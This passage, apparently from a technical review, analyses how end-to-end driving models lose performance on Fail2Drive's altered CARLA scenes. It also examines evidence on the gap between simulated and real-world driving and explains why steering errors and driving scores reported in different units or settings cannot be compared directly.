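| PDMLite-F2D (privileged rules) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo's success rate started at 79.3% and fell by 24.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 30.6%.

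Relative changes can mislead when a model starts from a low score. In scenes that require steering around an obstacle, UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. Orion's six-point fall in success is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

PDMLite-F2D is PDM-Lite with rules the team added for the new scenarios. Its result shows that a car can complete nearly all the altered routes, but not that hand-written rules handle surprises better, because the team knew what the surprises were when it wrote the added rules.

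The size of the fall depended heavily on what the model had to do in the altered scene. The next table covers HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models with a harmonic mean above 70 on the unaltered routes.

| What the car must do | Examples | Average change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Behave in an unfamiliar way | Wait at a fully blocked road, stay behind people walking in the lane | −53.6% |
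| Steer around something unfamiliar | Cars parked at odd angles, construction sites with parts missing | −33.6% |
| Slow down or stop for something unfamiliar | Animals, a braking car without brake lights | −7.2% |
| Ignore something harmless | A construction site beside the road, a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4.4% |

The models handled many of the unfamiliar reasons to brake, so they had not just memorised CARLA's pedestrians and cars. But HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had visible, human-like legs, and it often failed to recognise compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

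To steer around obstacles, the models depended much more on familiar cues, which differed from model to model. When the team removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT's fell from 100 to 0 when the team removed the cones but left the sign, as expected from the 2025 experiment. None of the four models scored above 23 when the team built obstacles from objects that CARLA's standard scenarios do not use as obstacles.

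### A blocked road and a picture of a road

In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. CARLA's standard obstacles always leave a way past, so the models' training data had no examples of an expert waiting for one to disappear. PlanT's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it also failed to stop reliably. In one case it correctly detected a vehicle in its path and still planned to drive at full speed.

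Another scenario places a large wall across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall has a full-size photograph of a road on it. The harmonic mean fell from about 100 to 0 for all four models. On one route, SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. On another, it reacted to the wall but tried to change lanes around it and crashed.

The photograph cannot fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it. A harmonic mean of zero also means that no model succeeded on the fifth route, where the wall was plain brick.

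In both scenarios, the unaltered route has no obstacle. The drops in performance therefore show that the models had not learned to wait at a blocked road, rather than that a change of appearance confused models that could otherwise wait. The same applies to the people walking in the lane, so most of the "unfamiliar behaviour" group compares an easy drive with a task that would be harder even if it were familiar.

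Bulat and colleagues tested blocked roads in finer steps by moving two parked cars closer together until the gap was too narrow. At widths the team classed as blocked, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs, while SimLingo pushed through with contact in all 12. Yet SimLingo had the higher driving score on those runs, 52.2 to 40.6, because it completed more of the route. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by removing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish.

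### Why poor perception is not a sufficient explanation

PlanT failed at the construction site without cones because it had learned to respond to cones. A camera model might hit an unfamiliar object because it never detected it, but PlanT received the sign's exact position, so better perception would not have helped. TransFuser++ planned to drive at full speed toward a vehicle it had detected, which suggests that missed detection did not cause its failure either.

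PlanT's results are less conclusive for hay bales and walls. The published version of PlanT 2.0 takes in static objects only from construction scenes, so these obstacles may not have reached its planner in a usable form.

Perception still matters in models that use cameras, despite PlanT's failure. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a supervisor program that checks a driving model's plans against its own picture of the scene. When the simulator's exact data replaced that picture, the combined system's success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, averaged over both kinds of route. Perception and planning can each cause failures, and correcting one does not prevent failures caused by the other.

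### TCP's fall before anything unfamiliar appears

TCP, a simple model with one front camera, had a driving score of 59.9 on Bench2Drive and 24.7 on Fail2Drive's unaltered routes. Its score on the altered routes was 24.5, so most of the drop from Bench2Drive was not due to the alterations. Orion and HiP-AD also scored lower on the unaltered routes than on Bench2Drive, by 25 and 13 points, whereas UniAD scored almost 2 points higher.

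The scoring rules probably account for part of TCP's fall. TCP succeeded on 39.1% of routes, so its driving score would have been at least 39.1 if each of those routes had scored 100. It scored 24.7, so some successful routes lost points. Slow driving could be the reason, since Fail2Drive's success rate ignores minimum-speed faults, according to *AutoAgent0*. Bench2Drive's newer rules don't count slow driving in the driving score, and other models gained 3 to 23 points under those rules, less than TCP's gap of 35 points.

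The routes could also be harder for TCP. They average 219 metres, compared with about 150 on Bench2Drive, and have a different mix of scenarios and speed limits. Familiarity with Town 13 can matter a lot. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left the town out of PlanT's training data, the model's normalised score on the official validation routes there fell from 28.6 to 13.4, although the data also became less varied. But TCP and UniAD both learned from Bench2Drive's training set, so an unfamiliar town does not readily explain why only TCP's score collapsed. Differences in the test software, such as how it supplies target points, are another possible cause.

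The published averages do not show how much each of these causes contributed. Rescoring TCP's runs without the slow-driving penalty would at least show how much of the drop in its score comes from the scoring rules.

### Are the altered scenes too artificial?

Gerstenecker and colleagues use the pairs to measure how much a controlled change affects a model, and they argue that this does not require every scene to be realistic. Few drivers will ever meet a wall printed with a photograph of a road, for example, and a model that fails there might still be safe on ordinary streets. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that the results carry over to real roads. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and they acknowledge that no test can cover every rare situation.

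The reply is convincing for a badly parked car or a missing warning sign, but less so for the wall. However, the main result does not depend on the wall. If the wall accounts for five of the 100 pairs, removing those pairs reduces SimLingo's relative fall in success from 31% to about 26%, and TransFuser++'s from 22% to about 17%.

The claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary is also questionable, because a simulator's graphics alone may cause a model to fail, as perhaps happened with Chauffeur in PreScan.

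Fail2Drive's toolbox lets researchers add their own scenes and uses an expert driver, PDMLite-F2D, to check that each new scene is solvable. However, the expert can fail where a better driver would not. In tests by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20.

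### Later results in 2026

The best success rate on the altered routes has risen since April, but the gap has not narrowed overall for models driving on their own. The table combines results from *BLUE*, *AutoAgent0* and *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Success, unaltered routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | −29% |
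| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −30% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17% |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | −18% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −5% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10% |

The first seven systems lost an average of 22% of their success rate, almost the same share as the original seven models. Their average drop in percentage points was larger, about 19 compared with 15. BridgeDrive had the highest success rate of the seven on altered routes, but it never stopped for the blocked gap between parked cars in Bulat and colleagues' test.

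BLUE is a small addition to SimLingo, which normally generates text about the scene before it plans. A network with 110,000 weights predicts for each frame whether the text will help, and SimLingo skips the text if not. BLUE gives SimLingo no new training on obstacles. It raised success by about five points on the unaltered routes and four on the altered ones, so the gap between them barely changed.

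RoG-DAgger, also built on SimLingo, did narrow the gap. Zhong and colleagues used a form of DAgger in which the expert takes over after a mistake or shortly before a crash becomes unavoidable, and trained the model on about 51,000 of the resulting examples. Success rose from 55% to 66% on altered routes and stayed almost the same on unaltered ones. The new model slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, although its training routes contained no such scene. The team also replaced SimLingo's language model, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new training examples, but the replacement made little difference on Bench2Drive.

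AutoAgent0 came closest to removing the gap. It rejects a driving model's plan if it looks unsafe, and a general vision-language model then chooses a recovery manoeuvre such as braking, reversing or steering around the obstacle. With SparseDriveV2, rejecting plans cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but lowered average success from 63% to 60%, because the car often had no alternative to stopping. Better object detection raised success to 74%, and the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83%.

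The team used some of the routes for calibration, but on the 80 pairs it held out, the combined system still succeeded on 85% of altered routes, compared with 52.5% for SparseDriveV2 alone. The recovery decisions take seconds, which is a serious delay in moving traffic. The team did not change SparseDriveV2, so its own plans remained as sensitive to unfamiliar scenes as before.

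## From simulator to road

A high score in CARLA or Udacity's simulator matters to an engineer only if the model also drives well in a physical vehicle. The sim-to-real gap has several sources, and removing one may leave the others.

### Where simulators differ from the road

The most visible difference between simulator and road is in the images. Udacity's simulator draws simple scenery. CARLA has detailed streets and changing weather, but its images are still far from photographs. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) measured the difference with networks that label each pixel as road or not road. They scored the overlap between each network's labels and the correct ones, with 100% being a perfect match. Networks transferred much better from photographs to CARLA than from CARLA to photographs. A network trained on CARLA images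 scored 97.5% in CARLA but only 56.7% on photographs, while one trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street photographs from dozens of cities, scored 87.4% on the photographs and 92.2% in CARLA.

Real sensors add noise, blur and sudden changes in brightness, and a real car takes time to respond to a command. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Udacity's simulator produces clean images with a delay that varies between computers, while CARLA's synchronous mode removes the delay.

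Vehicle dynamics are another source of error. Udacity's simulator turns the model's output directly into a wheel angle. CARLA also simulates suspension and tyre friction, but for its own vehicles rather than the car a team plans to use. Even a small electric car can drive differently from one hour to the next. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had to recharge theirs whenever the battery fell below 11.8 volts, because it drove worse at lower voltages.

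Udacity's lap-driving simulator has no other road users. CARLA has many, but they follow programmed rules that a model can exploit. On version 1 of the CARLA Leaderboard, for example, slow-driving models exploited the rules that pedestrians followed.

Dangerous situations are far more common in CARLA than on the road. The validation routes in Town 13 have about 100 staged scenarios in 12.4 km, or one every 124 metres. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues describe a Waymo benchmark built around events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. A model that fails one scenario in ten would fail about once every 1.2 km in Town 13. If similar situations arose every 1,000 km on real roads, it would fail about once every 10,000 km there. Converting a CARLA infraction rate into a real one therefore requires knowing how often each situation occurs.

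### Three claims about transfer

When researchers write that results "transfer" from simulation, they may mean any of three claims, each needing different evidence. To show that a model trained in simulation can drive a real vehicle, a team needs only the model, a vehicle and enough road. To show that a simulator ranks models correctly, the team must run many models in both settings and compare the rankings. To show that a simulator exposes the failures that would happen on the road, the team must run the same situations in both settings and count the failures that occurred only on the road and those that occurred only in simulation.

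A simulator can rank driving models correctly even if it gets their crash rates wrong. For example, if every model crashed twice as often in the simulator as on the road, the simulated crash rates would be too high, but the models would still be in the right order.

### From a simulated racetrack to a real one

In 2017, seventeen students on Udacity's self-driving car course used a simulator to prepare for a real racetrack. Their task was to get a Kia Soul to drive itself around Thunderhill Raceway in California using only one camera and GPS (Jördening and Navarro, 2017, *Adrenaline Fueled Development*). They had about six weeks to prepare for the event, Self Racing Cars, but they received the car only two days before it began (Liu and Navarro, 2017, *Racing From Student To Autonomous Vehicle Engineer*).

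Until then, the students worked in a modified version of Udacity's simulator and built a simulated Thunderhill track. They also examined samples from the car's sensors and found a "big difference" between the real and simulated data. *Development of an Autonomous Vehicle Control Strategy Using a Single Camera* (Navarro, Joerdening and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team developed a customised steering network in the two days between the car's arrival and the start. The brakes and steering both failed the day before the race. By the end of the event, the car had driven itself around every turn, but never all of them in one lap. Navarro and colleagues count this as several "semi-autonomous" laps and acknowledge that the method was not robust or reliable.

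Udacity's simulator mainly let the students practise collecting data and training networks before they had a car. The team developed the network that drove at the track, so the event is not evidence that a model trained in the simulator can drive a car.

### A CARLA-trained driver on a small truck

Müller and colleagues trained a driving network entirely in CARLA, then used it without further training on a one-fifth-scale truck.

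The truck's software worked in three stages. A network trained on Cityscapes first reduced the camera image to a map of road and not road. The driving network took this map and an instruction (left, straight or right) and predicted the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A simple controller then converted the waypoints into steering and throttle. Because the driving network received only the map and the instruction, and produced only waypoints, it did not have to adapt to the look of real streets or to the truck's mechanics.

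The driving network learned from 28 hours of an automated expert's driving in CARLA's Town 1, without traffic. The team trained it on the imperfect road maps that the Cityscapes network produced from CARLA's images, rather than the perfect ones CARLA could have supplied, so the driving network could learn to cope with the kinds of mistake it would meet on the truck.

In 11 trials on real roads, over distances of 10 to 50 metres, the best network that worked directly from camera images completed three. The three-stage system completed nine, and it completed all 11 when the team also altered the training images at random. This version then drove three longer routes, totalling 2.8 km and 23 turns, at about 14 km/h. It missed four turns on the first attempt and took all of them on the second. It scraped the curb or made other minor errors ten times, and it once drove onto the curb and got stuck.

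These results support the claim that a driving model trained in CARLA can steer a real vehicle, at least at low speed on quiet roads. But a network trained on real photographs interpreted the images. The system also had no information about traffic lights, signs or lane markings, so it could not have obeyed them.

### Ways of narrowing the gap

Müller and colleagues' results support replacing camera images with a more abstract input such as the road map, which looks much the same in sunshine and rain, or in CARLA and on a real street. Predicting waypoints instead of steering and throttle also helped, roughly doubling the success rate in CARLA's second town among networks that used camera images. However, the driving network loses anything the map leaves out, and it inherits the mistakes of the network that draws the map.

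Another method, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's images so widely that a real image looks like one more variation. Müller and colleagues tried it by training a network on 12 kinds of weather. This helped the network handle new weather in CARLA, but on the truck it did no better than a network trained without this variety. The test was weak because CARLA did not let the team change surface textures, which earlier work had varied. The team did vary the camera's height, angle and field of view in all their training data, and considered this crucial because the driving network otherwise adapted too closely to one camera position.

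A team can also translate simulated images into realistic ones, often with a CycleGAN. This system has two translators, G from simulated to real and H from real to simulated, and it learns from two sets of images that need not match. Other networks try to tell translated images from genuine ones, which forces the translators to produce convincing results. Convincing images are not enough for driving, however, because G could turn a left bend into a perfect photograph of a right bend. Training therefore also penalises the difference between an image and its round trip through both translators:

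|H(G(x)) − x|

The penalty discourages such changes but does not rule them out. For example, if G and H both swapped left and right, applying one after the other would still reproduce the original image.

Kaur, Tomar and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Domain Adaptation using Adversarial networks with Cyclic loss*, also trained a steering network on translated images with their original steering labels. This was a safeguard against translators that reverse bends, which would make those labels wrong. They translated real images from Comma.ai into the style of synthetic images from Udacity's simulator, so that a network trained on simulated data could use them. They report a 12% improvement in their measure of steering accuracy, but they had trouble training the translators and did not use the result to drive a car.

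Stocco and colleagues provide better evidence that translation can preserve the shape of the road. They needed to know how far their physical car was from the middle of its track, but the car could not measure this. The simulator recorded the distance for each simulated image, so they translated 5,362 of these images into realistic ones and used them to train a network to estimate the distance. On real images, the average error was 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width. The team took these test images by hand with the car standing still, on the same track used to train the translator, so the error could be larger on a moving car or another track.

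A fourth option is to train on simulated and real data together, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images from CARLA.

### LEAD and what a learner can see

LEAD refers to both an expert driver and the CARLA dataset it produced. Experts with privileged information act on facts their learners cannot observe. Nguyen and colleagues designed LEAD to fix this problem, which arises before a model leaves the simulator.

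PDM-Lite is the expert driver that many of the best models on Bench2Drive learned to imitate. It reacts to pedestrians who are hidden from view. It also knows the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it can pass through gaps that would be dangerous for a driver who has to estimate those values. A learner that copies this behaviour leaves too little room around other vehicles.

The LEAD expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view and accounts for how far the learner can see in the dark or bad weather. The learner doesn't receive the speed limit, so the expert drives no faster than nearby traffic, even where the limit is higher. It also brakes near visible hazards without waiting for a predicted collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

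To test the new expert, the team used it to collect as much data as PDM-Lite had supplied, in the same places, and trained the same model, TransFuser++, on each set. With the new data, the model's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The expert's own score on Longest6 v2 stayed at 73, so the model improved because the data was better for training, not because the expert drove better. The team has not tested whether the same principle would help with human demonstrations.

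Their final model, TFv6, combines this data with the changes to target points described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues describe the released dataset as 72 hours of driving in about 200 gigabytes. It includes a second set of sensor readings, rendered in CARLA from a shifted position, to teach recovery.

Nguyen and colleagues then added CARLA data when training a model for real images. They matched CARLA's cameras to those of each real benchmark and used only the labels that describe the scene, not the expert's driving, because the expert drives differently from the people in the real recordings. For the two NAVSIM benchmarks, they mixed 100,000 CARLA frames into the first 30 of 120 passes through the data and gradually phased them out. For Waymo's benchmark, they trained the model on CARLA for 30 passes and then on real data for another 30.

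| Benchmark | Car's own motion only | Camera model | Camera model with CARLA data | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 65.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 |
| Waymo | 7.31 | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 |

Training on CARLA data closed 11% of the remaining gap to the reference driver in NAVSIM v1, 13% in NAVSIM v2 and 42% in Waymo's benchmark, where human raters judge possible paths for the next five seconds. The reference driver is a human in NAVSIM v1 and Waymo's benchmark, and a planner with privileged information in NAVSIM v2. The gains are small but appear in all three tests, and each result is an average over three trained models.

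The table is evidence that CARLA's images can help a network interpret real scenes, but it doesn't show that driving skills learned in CARLA transfer, because the team left the expert's driving out. The camera model also differs from the TFv6 that scored 95 on Bench2Drive, which used lidar and radar as well. Not all of the real benchmarks provide those sensors. On Longest6 v2, a camera-only TFv6 scored 43, compared with 54 for an otherwise identical version with all three sensors. None of the three real benchmarks lets a model drive continuously, and Nguyen and colleagues leave tests on a real vehicle to future work.

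### Do simulated failures happen on a real track?

Stocco and colleagues directly compared failures in simulated and real driving using a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car. They copied its 11-metre indoor track into the Donkey Car simulator, which is separate from both Udacity's simulator and CARLA. They tested two copies each of DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, one trained on simulated laps and the other on real laps.

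All six copies drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The simulated and physical cars had almost the same distribution of steering angles, but the physical car took a less smooth path, with sharper corrections, a difference that could not be seen by comparing steering outputs alone.

The team then altered the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three models, that made 285 tests in each setting. They scored each failure by whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the track. Scores matched in 165 tests (58%), and were worse on the physical track in 76 (27%) and in simulation in 44 (15%). Simulation was especially misleading for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, where the cars passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but only 7 on the physical track.

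The most important cases for a tester are those the simulated car passes. The team followed up 86 such tests, and the physical car failed 25 of them (29%). Failures in simulation predicted the physical result more reliably, as about nine in ten also occurred on the physical track. That agreement is partly due to the difficulty of the tests, since the physical car failed 72% of them overall.

Software also added the same effects to the images in both settings. Agreement might be lower for failures with natural causes, such as glare or a slippery floor.

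Adversarial attacks, which add a small pattern to every image to push the steering to one side, were more harmful in the simulator than on the physical track. Of 36 such tests, 16 had milder results on the physical track and none had worse ones. Chauffeur stayed on the track in all 12 of its physical tests but in only 4 of the simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images makes the pattern less effective.

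They also looked for a way to predict which tests that passed in simulation would fail physically. Physically repeating only the half of these tests in which the model was most uncertain about its steering would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and avoided 44 physical tests. They report that this would save about 13 hours, but at their estimate of five minutes a test, it would save less than four.

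### Combining two simulators

A failure may be more likely to be real if it appears in two different simulators than if it appears in only one. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested this idea with Udacity's simulator and BeamNG, which models a vehicle as a flexible structure instead of a rigid body. They called the pair "digital siblings".

A program generated winding roads and searched for ones that brought the car close to the edge. The team ran each road in both simulators and grouped the roads by their number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest bend. They then multiplied the two failure rates for each group. If a model failed on every road in a group in Udacity's simulator but on none in BeamNG, the product was zero. Multiplying the rates removes false alarms but also hides real failures that appear in only one simulator. The product is also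 not a true probability, since a failure rate of 50% in both simulators gives a product of 25%.

The team compared these predictions with failures in the Donkey Car's simulator instead of driving the physical car on the roads. The table shows the correlations for models that used ordinary simulated images.

| Model | BeamNG | Udacity's simulator | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
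| Chauffeur | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

When the team translated the images into realistic ones, the combined correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.46. Across both kinds of image, combining the simulators beat each one alone in four of six cases, but by a clear margin only for DAVE-2. Combining them is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong simulator. Udacity's simulator was the weaker predictor in five of the six cases, even though it and the Donkey Car simulator both use the Unity game engine and the same physics software, so simulators that share an engine can still disagree.

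### Separating images from mechanics

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to find out which part of the gap is most harmful. They also used a Donkey Car, with a camera and a depth sensor, and tested an end-to-end system and a modular one on indoor tracks with obstacles.

The study compared four set-ups. In the first, the car and its surroundings were both simulated. In the second, a physical car moved around a room, but the driving system received simulated images from the car's current position. In the third, known as mixed reality, it received real images with virtual obstacles added. The fourth was an ordinary physical test. Replacing the simulated car with a physical one shows the effect of mechanics, and replacing simulated images with real ones shows the effect of appearance.

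Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in mechanics did. Mixed reality came closest to the ordinary physical tests and was the only alternative that reproduced their failures, partly because everything in a mixed-reality image except the obstacles is real. The method still has a practical advantage over ordinary physical tests, since a car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage.

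### How far a small car can stand for a large one

These physical tests used small vehicles, and the scale affects some parts of the gap more than others. A small car still drives in real light, with a real camera and real delays. Stocco and colleagues' car had a top speed of 1.4 metres a second and took 21 images a second, so it moved up to 6.7 cm between images, or 13% of the width of its track. At the same camera rate, a full-size car travelling at 50 km/h would move 66 cm, or 19% of the width of a 3.5-metre lane. The small car is therefore a reasonable test of how delay affects a model's driving.

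The small car is a poor test of weight and grip. With typical tyre grip on a dry surface, it could stop from full speed in about 12 cm, less than half its own length. The full-size car would need about 12 metres, nearly three times its length. The effects of load, suspension and wet roads on braking and cornering do not scale down in any simple way. The indoor tests also had no traffic, so they provide no evidence about the behaviour of other road users. Tests on small cars are most useful as a warning, because if a result fails to carry over to a slow car on a simple track, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a busy road.

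### Simulators rebuilt from real recordings

Some newer simulators avoid artificial scenery by rebuilding real streets from recorded drives. HUGSIM, a research simulator, and AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, let a model drive through these scenes in a closed loop.

HUGSIM uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a great many soft, coloured blobs in space. Software adjusts the position, shape, colour and transparency of the blobs until images of them match the recorded ones. It can then render the scene from positions where no camera has been. The rebuilt scene has depth, so poles and buildings keep their shape, whereas NVIDIA's 2016 simulator distorted them.

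NAVSIM v2 uses the same technique in a more limited way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it first scores the plan a model makes from a real image. It then scores the plans the model makes from rendered images of nearby positions, giving the most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended. This tests, without a full simulation, whether the model can recover from a small departure.

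Rebuilt scenes use the layouts of real streets and look more like them, but they do much less to reduce the other differences between simulator and road. Software still has to calculate how the car moves. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements, whatever the model does, or follow programmed rules as in CARLA. Images also become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras never saw some of the surfaces that come into view. Even small image errors call for caution, because a network can learn to use errors that a person would not notice, as NVIDIA found in 2019.

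Rebuilt scenes also allow only short drives. Nguyen and colleagues call CARLA the only widely used simulator that supports long ones. In their results, HiP-AD and SimLingo score similarly on Bench2Drive's short routes, but on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, HiP-AD scores 7 and SimLingo 22.

### No real-world check of CARLA's rankings

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to rank the same models both by CARLA score and by how well they drive a real vehicle. Aich and colleagues come close, because they tested models in CARLA and on a radio-controlled car, but they used each setting to check whether error on recorded data predicts how well a model drives, not to compare the two. Their CARLA models also used lidar, which the physical car lacked.

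The little evidence from other comparisons is mixed. In Stocco and colleagues' tests with altered images, DAVE-2 passed the most both in simulation and on a physical track, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch. But three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the differences were smaller on the physical track, where DAVE-2 passed only 6 more tests than Epoch, compared with 20 more in simulation.

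Müller and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for networks that used camera images. In CARLA, altering the training images or varying the weather improved the networks that predicted waypoints, but on the truck, the version trained without either change did best. That version completed only three of 11 trials, so the reversal may be due to chance, as the team acknowledges. The systems that used road maps beat the camera networks in both settings, which suggests that large differences between designs may carry over more reliably than small ones.

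Most of CARLA's leading models learned from the simulator's images and would probably drive badly on real ones, so a team would have to retrain each model on real data before testing it in the real world. The test would then compare designs rather than the trained models that earned the scores, but it could still show whether a design that does well in CARLA is a good choice for a real car.

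## What must match before two scores can be compared

Two driving scores can be the same number and describe very different driving. The simplest cause is a difference in units.

### Converting steering errors

An error of 0.1 on Udacity's road recordings is much smaller than an error of 0.1 in its simulator. The road labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, so 0.1 is 5.7 degrees at the steering wheel. The front-wheel angle is the steering-wheel angle divided by the steering ratio, which is the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. With a ratio of 15, this error is 0.38 degrees at the front wheels. *yaw_controller.py*, from Udacity's course code, does the reverse conversion.

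Udacity's simulator records steering on a scale from −1 to 1. *CarND Behavioral Cloning P3*, a student's account of the course project, traces this scale to the simulator's code, which divides each angle by a maximum of 25 degrees before logging it. An error of 0.1 is therefore 2.5 degrees at the front wheels, about 6.5 times the angle for the same error in the road data. That factor would be 6.1 with a steering ratio of 14, or 7.0 with a ratio of 16. Mean squared error squares the factor, so the same MSE represents a squared angle error about 43 times larger in the simulator.

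CARLA also uses a scale from −1 to 1, but the angle each value represents depends on the vehicle, as *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) notes. In *Self-Supervised Steering Angle Prediction for Vehicle Control Using Visual Odometry* (2021), a value of 1 meant 70 degrees. The last column below gives the radius of the curve that a car with a wheelbase of 2.85 metres would follow with its wheels held at that angle.

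| Scale | An error of 0.1 at the front wheels | Radius of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity road recordings (radians at the steering wheel) | 0.38° | 430 m |
| Udacity simulator (1 = 25°) | 2.5° | 65 m |
| CARLA, if 1 = 70° | 7° | 23 m |
| NVIDIA's DAVE-2 labels (1/r, in metres) | 16° | 10 m |

The last row shows the effect of misreading a unit. Du and colleagues described Udacity's road labels as 1/r, and a reader who accepted this would overestimate every error by a factor of about 40.

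The main evidence that the road labels are in radians is the file format. *self driving*, a script for exploring what appears to be one of Udacity's later recordings, reads the steering from a field called SteeringWheelAngle. ROS's *dbw_ford_msgs*, a set of messages for a computer-controlled Lincoln MKZ, includes this type of steering report, and the current ROS definition gives the angle in radians. That definition is newer than the recordings, but the label values are also about the right size for radians.

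Baselines with similar RMSEs can represent very different steering errors if their units differ. A program that always predicts zero has an RMSE of 0.2076 on Udacity's road test, and always predicting the mean would give 0.204 on Zhang's simulator recording. At the front wheels, the first is 0.8 degrees and the second is 5.1. Dividing a model's error by the baseline error on the same frames removes the unit, but it doesn't correct for one set of frames being harder than another. Komanda's 0.0483, for example, is 23% of the road baseline.

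Researchers may also leave out different frames from the same recordings. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* removed all Udacity frames recorded below 15 metres a second (54 km/h), to discard bad steering readings, and halved the frame rate. Drivers rarely turn at a junction that fast, so the filter probably removed much of the sharpest steering. Errors on the remaining frames aren't comparable with scores from the 2016 challenge.

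### One method on Udacity and CARLA images

In *QDCNN*, Meghanath, Das and colleagues (2025) tested a method on images from both Udacity's simulator and CARLA. Their software removes shadows from an image, finds the edges of the lane and reduces them to two lines. The slopes of these lines go into a small quantum circuit, which the team simulated on an ordinary computer. The output is left, right or straight. The team tried six variants, combining three ways of grouping the lines with two kinds of circuit. The table gives the accuracy of the three variants that did best on at least one set of images.

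| Variant | Udacity, Track 1 | Udacity, Track 2 | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image split in half, one-qubit comparison | 70% | 40% | 23% |
| Image split in half, trained circuit | 33% | 60% | 41% |
| Lines grouped by spectral clustering, trained circuit | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The variant that did best on Track 1 was right less than a third of the time on the CARLA images, which is worse than random guessing. Quoting "70% on Udacity and 60% on CARLA" would therefore combine results from two different methods.

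The test sets also seem tiny. Most accuracies in the team's tests with simulated quantum noise are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 images per set. The difference between 70% and 60% would then be three images.

No model drove in CARLA. The team took its CARLA images, which show roads in the rain, from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, and it reports no driving in Udacity's simulator either. The results show only that, on each set of images, at least one of the six variants chose the direction more accurately than guessing would. To learn whether skill in one simulator carries over to the other, a team would have to let the same trained model drive in both, with its steering converted to the right scale. That test would cover only road following, because Udacity's tracks are empty.

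Meghanath and colleagues also list their 70.56% beside figures of 80% to 99.56% from other papers, in a column that covers both accuracy and success rate. Two of those figures come from a review of path-planning algorithms. Ranking these scores is meaningless because the share of images a program classifies correctly is a different quantity from the share of trips on which a planner succeeds.

### Data, experts and sensors in CARLA

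A CARLA driving score measures a whole system, including its training data and sensors. A higher score on the same test can therefore show that one system drives better without showing that its network is better designed.

The training sets should match in hours of driving as well as in number of frames. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports collecting 3.1 million CARLA frames to match the amount of data in earlier work. One earlier dataset had 3 million frames from eight towns, recorded at two frames a second, which is about 417 hours of driving. Another had 2.9 million frames from four towns, recorded at 25 frames a second, which is only about 32 hours. Neighbouring frames at 25 a second are nearly identical, so each frame in the second dataset probably taught a model much less.

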